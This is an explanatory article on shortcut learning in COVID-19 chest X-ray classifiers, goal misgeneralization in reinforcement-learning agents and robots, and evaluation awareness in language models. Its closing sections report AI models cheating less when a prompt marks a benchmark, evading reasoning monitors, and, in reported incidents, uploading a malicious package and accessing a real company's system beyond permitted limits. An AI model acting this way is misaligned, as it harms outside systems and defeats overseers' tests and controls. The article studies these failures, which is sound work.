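Some datasets had an even cruder difference between classes, the patients' ages. According to *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), several research groups took their X-rays without COVID-19 from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could separate those groups by rib cage size.

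### Testing on the other dataset

DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on either the mixed dataset or the Valencia films, then tested them on new films from both. Networks trained on the mixed dataset did very well on new films from that dataset but lost about half of their predictive performance on the Valencia films. Networks trained on the Valencia films had a similar drop on the mixed dataset, so taking all the films from one region had not solved the problem.

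*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020) reviewed 61 papers on COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans, and 47 of them reported only internal validation, with no test on data from an outside source.

X-rays taken before the pandemic provide a simple external test because none of them can show COVID-19. In *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020), a public model called COVID-Net wrongly flagged up to 61% of such X-rays. Another model, CoroNet, flagged only 1.3% but missed most confirmed cases in a separate dataset, so a low false-alarm rate on old X-rays is not enough to show that a model can reliably detect COVID-19.

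### Ruling out model size and labels

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop. One was that large networks are especially prone to learning irrelevant details, so they tried AlexNet, an older and simpler design, and a logistic regression on features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. Neither reduced the drop. The logistic regression is the better evidence against this explanation, because AlexNet has more weights than DenseNet-121 despite its simpler design.

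A small model offers little protection against shortcuts if an image's source is easy to recognize, as the probing experiments suggest. Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*) that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while changing the data had a large one.

The other explanation was that the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. X-rays in scientific publications probably show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. The team relabeled the Valencia X-rays, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, so the difference in labels is unlikely to be the main cause, though the patients could still have differed in other ways, such as how sick they were.

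### Maps and generated X-rays

Next, to find the features that the networks used, the researchers made attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of using a single black one. A black film border can therefore receive attribution if that area is brighter in some of the reference images.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted left and right markers, whose style differed between sources. Other highlighted areas included arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the shoulders. These results suggested which features to test, but did not show how much each one affected the diagnosis.

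The team then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that convert between two groups of pictures. One made COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and the other did the reverse. Converting an X-ray and then converting it back had to reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

The generators made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, so the data did contain real signs of COVID-19. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the films' borders. The original classifiers reliably switched their predicted diagnosis when given the converted films.

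The generators learned from the films, not from the classifiers, so the changes they made show how the two groups of films differ. The classifiers switched their diagnoses, so they responded to at least some of those changes. But each conversion altered the lungs, markers and borders together, so this test cannot show which changes affected the diagnoses.

### Swapping the markers

To separate these effects, DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film and recorded the change in the network's log-odds of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also moved the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive films, and compared the effect with that of moving random patches there.

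| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film receives the negative film's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film receives the positive film's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative film move to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

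The last column is calculated from the published p-values, which equal (r + 1)/(n + 1) when r of n random patches have a larger effect than the marker. The random patches control for pasting errors. Because they come from the other film, they also carry its source's contrast and noise, so the comparison shows what the marker adds beyond those cues.

The control does not cover everything unusual about a marker, because markers are small and bright with sharp edges and most random patches are not. Swapping in a different marker from the same source would show whether the network responded to the marker's style or to any bright lettering.

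The marker results in the table come from one pair of films. The p-values show that the marker had an unusually strong effect in those films, but not how often markers determine the diagnosis across the dataset. Even an effect this large does not necessarily change the diagnosis.

### Shortcuts that also worked on the other dataset

The networks' remaining performance on the other dataset may not have come from signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained separate networks to predict a patient's sex and the X-ray projection (front to back or back to front), and these also worked well on films from new hospitals. If COVID-19 was more common in men, for example, or doctors used one projection more often for COVID-19 patients, a classifier could use sex or projection to predict COVID-19 in both datasets.

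Patient position was a stronger candidate because moving the shoulders had already changed a prediction. Positive and negative films differed in position in a similar way in both datasets, so relying on position could also help a network on the external test.

The external test was vulnerable to this problem because its positive and negative films came from different sources. Testing on new hospitals is more informative if each hospital supplies both kinds of film. Even then, the test can miss a shortcut that works at all of them, for example if hospitals everywhere position their sickest patients differently from other patients.

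DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They reason that half of that performance disappeared on the external test and that shared shortcuts explain part of the rest. This is plausible, but the tests did not measure how much of the performance came from signs of disease and how much from shortcuts. Sex can be predicted from an X-ray, but that does not show that the COVID-19 networks used it. The external score can also understate what a network has learned about the disease, because a misleading shortcut can outweigh real evidence, as it did in the pneumothorax network that relied on chest drains.

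### Removing the disease but keeping the source

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) later tested the source cues together. It trained a classifier on COVID-19 films from the Valencia region and negative films from MIMIC-CXR in Boston, then used an image generator to remove signs of COVID-19 from positive films. The generator changed only the areas inside boxes around those signs, so the markers and most other traces of the source remained.

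The edits produced 2,774 films that should have counted as negative. As a control, the team tested a second classifier whose positive and negative training films all came from the Valencia region.

| Classifier's training films | Accuracy on real films | Accuracy on edited films |
|---|---|---|
| Positive from Valencia, negative from Boston | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Both from Valencia | 74.4% | 76.0% |

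The first classifier still diagnosed COVID-19 in about 94% of the edited films. Poor editing is unlikely to explain this, because the control classifier did about as well on edited films as on real ones. The experiment shows that the first classifier relied heavily on something outside the boxes, and no one has to guess which marker or border was responsible. However, someone has to mark the disease, and any signs of disease outside the boxes would remain.

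Positive and negative films from the same region can still differ in ways unrelated to disease. *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (2026) trained models on positive and negative films from two releases of the same Valencia collection, and all of them failed when tested on 126 outside films. An older type of detector had produced 62% of the positive training films and 45% of the negative ones. The models could have used that difference as a shortcut, but the labels may also have differed.

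### Detectors for contrast and sharpness

Covering the markers would still leave differences in contrast and sharpness. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* masked everything outside the lungs in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset pooled from several sources. The networks' performance on new COVIDx films did not change, so the text and symbols at the edges could not have been the only shortcut.

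Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a way to look for such differences before anyone trains a diagnostic model:

1. Take 46,894 normal X-rays from one hospital and divide them randomly into two groups.
2. Change the contrast of one group and train a network to tell the groups apart. It cannot use disease, because all the films are normal. Train another network in the same way for sharpness.
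3. Test each detector on COVID-19 data that should have no such shortcut. Its AUC for separating positive from negative films should be about 0.5.
4. Add the shortcut to that data and test again. The AUC should be close to 1, or to 0 if the shortcut is in the negative films.
5. Run the detectors that pass both tests on other datasets.

For the third step, the team used films from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, whose positive and negative films came from the same hospitals and period. They also trained one diagnostic model on these films and another on COVIDx. The table gives the AUCs of the detectors and both diagnostic models.

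| Test films | Sharpness detector | Contrast detector | Model trained on COVIDx | Model trained on Henry Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 | – |
| Henry Ford | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia region | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC, a US collection | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

A developer who compared only internal scores would have chosen the COVIDx model, which did much worse everywhere else. A perfect score was also suspicious, because some infected patients have no visible signs on an X-ray.

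The detectors show that COVIDx contains differences in contrast and sharpness that a model could exploit, but not that the diagnostic model used them or that they caused its whole loss. Zhang and colleagues describe the other datasets as free of intrinsic shortcuts, but they tested for only two kinds. A small difference could also go unnoticed, because the sharpness detector scored 0.56 even on the supposedly clean Henry Ford films.

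The contrast detector also separated real X-rays from ones made by the image generator RoentGen, with an AUC of 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95. Cooke and colleagues built their editing tool, RoentMod, on that generator. RoentMod edits real X-rays, so the difference in contrast may be smaller, but a diagnostic model could still respond to it instead of the added disease.

### Should explanations be required?

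DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI, which for them includes generated images as well as attribution maps, before a model enters clinical use. Their experiments support requiring an audit, but attribution maps alone would not have been enough. The maps only suggested that the markers and shoulders mattered, and editing the images confirmed it.

In earlier experiments with planted shortcuts, maps missed some cues and highlighted others that the model barely used, which is another reason for caution. Adebayo and colleagues advise using a map to confirm a suspected visible cue on images that contain it.

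Saliency maps also give doctors little warning of individual errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH films and tested them on films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each diagnosis, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this separated correct positive findings from false alarms. The table gives the AUCs for a DenseNet-121, with the model's confidence for comparison.

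| Test films | Concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The researchers also combined confidence with a second check, whether the model gave a similar answer for a mirrored film. Adding the map to this combination, with weights set on NIH films, lowered the AUC in Hanoi by 0.023. At the NIH, errors had been slightly more likely when the map concentrated more on the chest, but in Hanoi the reverse was true.

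These results concern single predictions, whereas DeGrave and colleagues used maps to audit a whole model. Janizek told the team's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only with many. A rule that required only explanations could therefore let a developer submit a few reassuring maps. A more useful rule would require developers to edit suspected features and report how much the predictions changed compared with control edits.

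### What each test added

The last two rows of the table come from the later experiments, which used different models and data.

| Test | Finding | What it could not have shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| New films from the training sources | Very high performance | Whether the networks recognized the disease or the source |
| Films from the other dataset | About half of the performance disappeared | Why it disappeared, or whether shared shortcuts supported the rest |
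| Simpler models and stricter labels | The gap remained | Which features the networks used |
| Attribution maps | Markers, film edges and shoulders stood out | How much each feature affected the diagnosis |
| Generated X-rays | Changes to lungs, markers and borders together switched the diagnosis | Which change mattered |
| Swapped markers and moved shoulders | Predictions changed more than with nearly all random patches | How often these features decide a diagnosis, or whether there are other shortcuts |
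| Predicting sex and projection | Both were readable at new hospitals | Whether the COVID-19 networks used them |
| Removing signs of disease | About 94% of edited films still counted as positive | Which trace of the source was responsible |
| Contrast and sharpness detectors | COVIDx had both differences | Whether a diagnostic model used them, or whether other shortcuts were present |

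## What these cases imply for detecting misgeneralization

The COVID-19 networks did well on new films from their training sources because recognizing the source of those films gave the same answers as recognizing the disease. The same ambiguity can arise in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, we cannot tell from the reward which one the agent has learned to pursue.

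*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the failure that can follow. An agent trained on one reward misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of that reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random has a capability failure instead. The paper formally separates the two by whether a program that pursues some reward explains the agent's behavior better than a program that follows a fixed pattern without pursuing anything.

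*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems trained without rewards. Its definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave there in a way that fits some other goal. A model counts as capable if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. It need not want anything or represent a goal internally. The pneumothorax network that relied on chest drains arguably qualifies, since recalibrating its scores was enough to recover much of its accuracy on the misleading films, but a classifier that fails because a new camera blurs every animal does not qualify.

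### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original design, in which the character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, where going to the coin and going right always earned the same reward, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still ran skillfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

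The levels had varied layouts, so the agents could not succeed by memorizing a route. But a test on new layouts with the coin still at the end would have been an internal test, much like a test on new pictures from the same camera traps.

Even when a test moves the coin, its results can look falsely reassuring without a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay on the way. The trained agent may have gained the difference just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

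### How many counterexamples are enough?

Goal generalization improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, and more randomization helped further. If the 55.5% baseline applies to their version of the game, an agent that always went right would have missed the coin in about 0.9% of all training levels (44.5% of 2%). Its average training score would have been almost perfect, yet training moved the agents away from always going right.

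Counterexamples worked much less well for pneumonia. In the cohort with pneumonia rates of 9% and 1%, a tenth of the pneumonia patients came from the hospital with the lower rate, and the network still did badly in Indiana. The log-odds formula suggests that this is because the signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are often weak, so the hospital remains useful evidence even when it is sometimes misleading. A coin is easy to see, so once the agent has located it, knowing that coins are usually on the right adds nothing. A few counterexamples are therefore more likely to be enough when the intended evidence is clear.

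The location of the counterexamples also matters. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Cheese near the corner does little to distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner, because heading for the corner brings the mouse close to the cheese anyway.

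### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robot training data have the same structure as pooled hospital data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to film a few tasks from a few viewpoints, so the view can reveal the task. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three robot models trained on this collection all tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one laboratory's data and the can task from another's.

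They then reproduced the problem with a real robot arm. They took π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. In the test, they gave the robot one task's instruction while showing it the other task's view. People scored the degree to which the robot performed the task that matched the view instead of the instruction.

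| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images of each task from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object helped even though the original two tasks were still tied to their viewpoints. Each viewpoint now appeared with two possible tasks, so the robot had to use the instruction to choose between them. The extra demonstrations could also have helped by giving the robot more practice, but the generated images reduced the shortcut too, without adding any demonstrations.

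To explain such results, the researchers measured how strongly the viewpoint *v* predicts the task *u*. In the formula, I is the information that the two share and H is entropy, a measure of variety, both in bits:

normalized information = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

For two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, this becomes 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four viewpoints, C is 8 and the result is 0.33.

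That drop in the ratio makes variety look more protective than it is. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies the dataset an episode came from, which is one full bit of information. The ratio falls only because the episodes vary more in ways the viewpoint does not predict. Overlap between the datasets, by contrast, reduces the shared information itself. If all the pairings on the robot arm were equally common, filming the third object from both viewpoints would have cut the shared information from 1 bit to 0.5.

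More variety can even make generalization worse. In a simulation, the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. A developer who counted viewpoints would have judged the second dataset better.

### What carries over from images

In all these systems, a test is informative only if it includes a case on which the two rules disagree.

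| System | Intended rule | Rule that also fit the training data | Case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife classifier | Name the animal | Name the camera's usual animal | A coyote at a camera that mostly photographs deer |
| CoinRun agent | Go to the coin | Go right | A coin in the middle of the level |
| Robot arm | Follow the instruction | Do the task usually filmed from this view | One task's instruction with the other task's view |

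The tester also has to record what the system does instead of the intended task. In the robot simulations, models stopped following the viewpoint before they learned the right task, so the success rate was zero both for models that still relied on this shortcut and for those that had just dropped it.

A system that passes one such test may still have learned a third rule, neither the intended one nor the one the test checks for. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknown values. Gopher was supposed to ask the user for each unknown value and then answer. It also handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not just learned to ask two questions. But when a problem had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, which only a problem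 with no unknowns could reveal.

A failed test can be ambiguous too. The CoinRun agent might have been heading to the right, or toward the tall wall that always stood behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to support the explanation that it was heading to the right.

Cues that nobody suspects remain hard to find, as they were with attribution maps. Xing, Luo and colleagues could swap the viewpoints on their own robot because they had created the link between viewpoint and task. For models trained on the full Open X-Embodiment collection, they showed that shortcuts existed but could not identify which features the models used.

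### When nobody can list the sites

A hospital can list its scanners and an ecologist can list the cameras in a survey, but nobody has a list of the situations a general-purpose agent will meet as it writes software, browses the web and sends email. A tester can invent hundreds of situations, but they are not a random sample of the ones the agent will meet, so the earlier calculations of how many sites a test needs do not apply.

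An agent can also create new conditions through its actions, which an image classifier cannot do. In one game Shah and colleagues studied, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When the only change was to lengthen the episodes to 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, did not have this problem.

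Removing the subject is also harder when a user asks an agent to fix a program. A researcher can paint out a jaguar, and CoinRun's designers can make the coin invisible. But the evidence of what the user wants is spread across the request, the code and ordinary expectations about what is acceptable, so researchers can't cleanly remove it.

Changing an agent's surroundings can change the correct answer, whereas changing the hillside behind a coyote does not. An agent that attacks a server in a security exercise may be doing its job, but it should stop if the server belongs to a real company. The tester therefore has to decide what the agent should do in each version of a test before interpreting a change in its behavior, or the lack of one.

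### Models that recognize a test

Many current language models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. This resembles a classifier's ability to recognize which hospital an image came from. If a model behaves well when a situation looks like a test and differently when it does not, its test results may not carry over to real use. Any test, even one with new tasks, could then act as an internal test because it still looks like a test.

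*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 already often recognized tests. The latest models show more of this evaluation awareness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. The card reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground.

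But a model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, just as a network can encode the scanner without using it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), makes this distinction for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Based on Mythos 5.2's internal features, a judge model labeled 43% of its audit transcripts as containing a choice shaped by awareness of the test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post points out that these figures do not show whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

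Editing the cue gives more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

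The newer model's behavior depended strongly on the line. According to the post, this result is tentative, and it comes from one task. The line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well, so a useful control would be a request for honest work that doesn't mention a test.

A difference this large could badly distort a safety estimate. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of situations it classifies as tests and 34% of other situations, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%, less than a third of its 34% rate in real use.

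One remedy is to make tests look more like real use, much as researchers matched hip X-rays on scanner and department. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's Deployment Simulation recreates real usage and sharply lowered the rate at which models recognized a test. GPT-5.2 had recognized 99.72% of the older tests as tests. OpenAI also found only one kind of attack whose frequency differed at least tenfold between the simulation and real use. This result is encouraging, but the standard is loose, since a ninefold difference would not have counted.

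In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

### Agents that explained away the real internet

The opposite mistake is to treat a real situation as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyzes several such incidents. Anthropic had given Claude models hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

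The model could recognize evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way.

Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A tester who measured only what the model wrote would have thought the added signs had changed its behavior. When Anthropic stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated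 way to upload.

A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. Similar edits separated two possible causes of the attack.

| Edit to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
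| A direct message forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but whether it had permission did matter. This is the same logic as swapping film markers, and it works on an agent's transcript too. But the replays start in the middle of an episode, so they also reflect the influence of whatever the model did earlier.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the risk of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Other tests could easily have given a false sense of safety. In a later simulation inspired by a different incident, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, Mythos 5 never carried out the attack, but in a simulation of the hacking exercises, it took a severely harmful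 action in 82% of runs.

Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were fake. Because they were right, the test cannot show what they would do on the real internet.

### Is this a different kind of failure?

These incidents arguably differ in kind from image shortcuts. A wildlife classifier that relies on a hillside makes a wrong guess, but an agent can use everything it knows to pursue the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues argue can lead to arbitrarily bad results. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual remedies may backfire, because an agent that plans toward the wrong goal will pursue it more effectively if it better understands how the world works.

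Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. This diagnosis also sounds unlike a shortcut, because the X-ray networks did not recognize that a marker was misleading and then justify using it.

Part of the explanation may still be a rule that worked in training and failed elsewhere. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean toward concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure, much as a classifier might apply Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate in Indiana. But the company found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training. A mistaken assumption about simulations also cannot explain why Mythos 5 often continued after acknowledging that its target might be real.

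Recklessness fits the comparison better. If every training task has an allowed solution, "finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" can earn the same reward. Anthropic has built environments that separate these rules by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Placing a coin in the middle of a level separates two rules in the same way. When Anthropic added more environments designed to teach appropriate limits to the training of a partly trained version of Mythos 5, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. The released Mythos 5, trained without the added environments, scored about 4.1. All three scores come from simulated scenarios, so a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a simulation could still do worse in real use.
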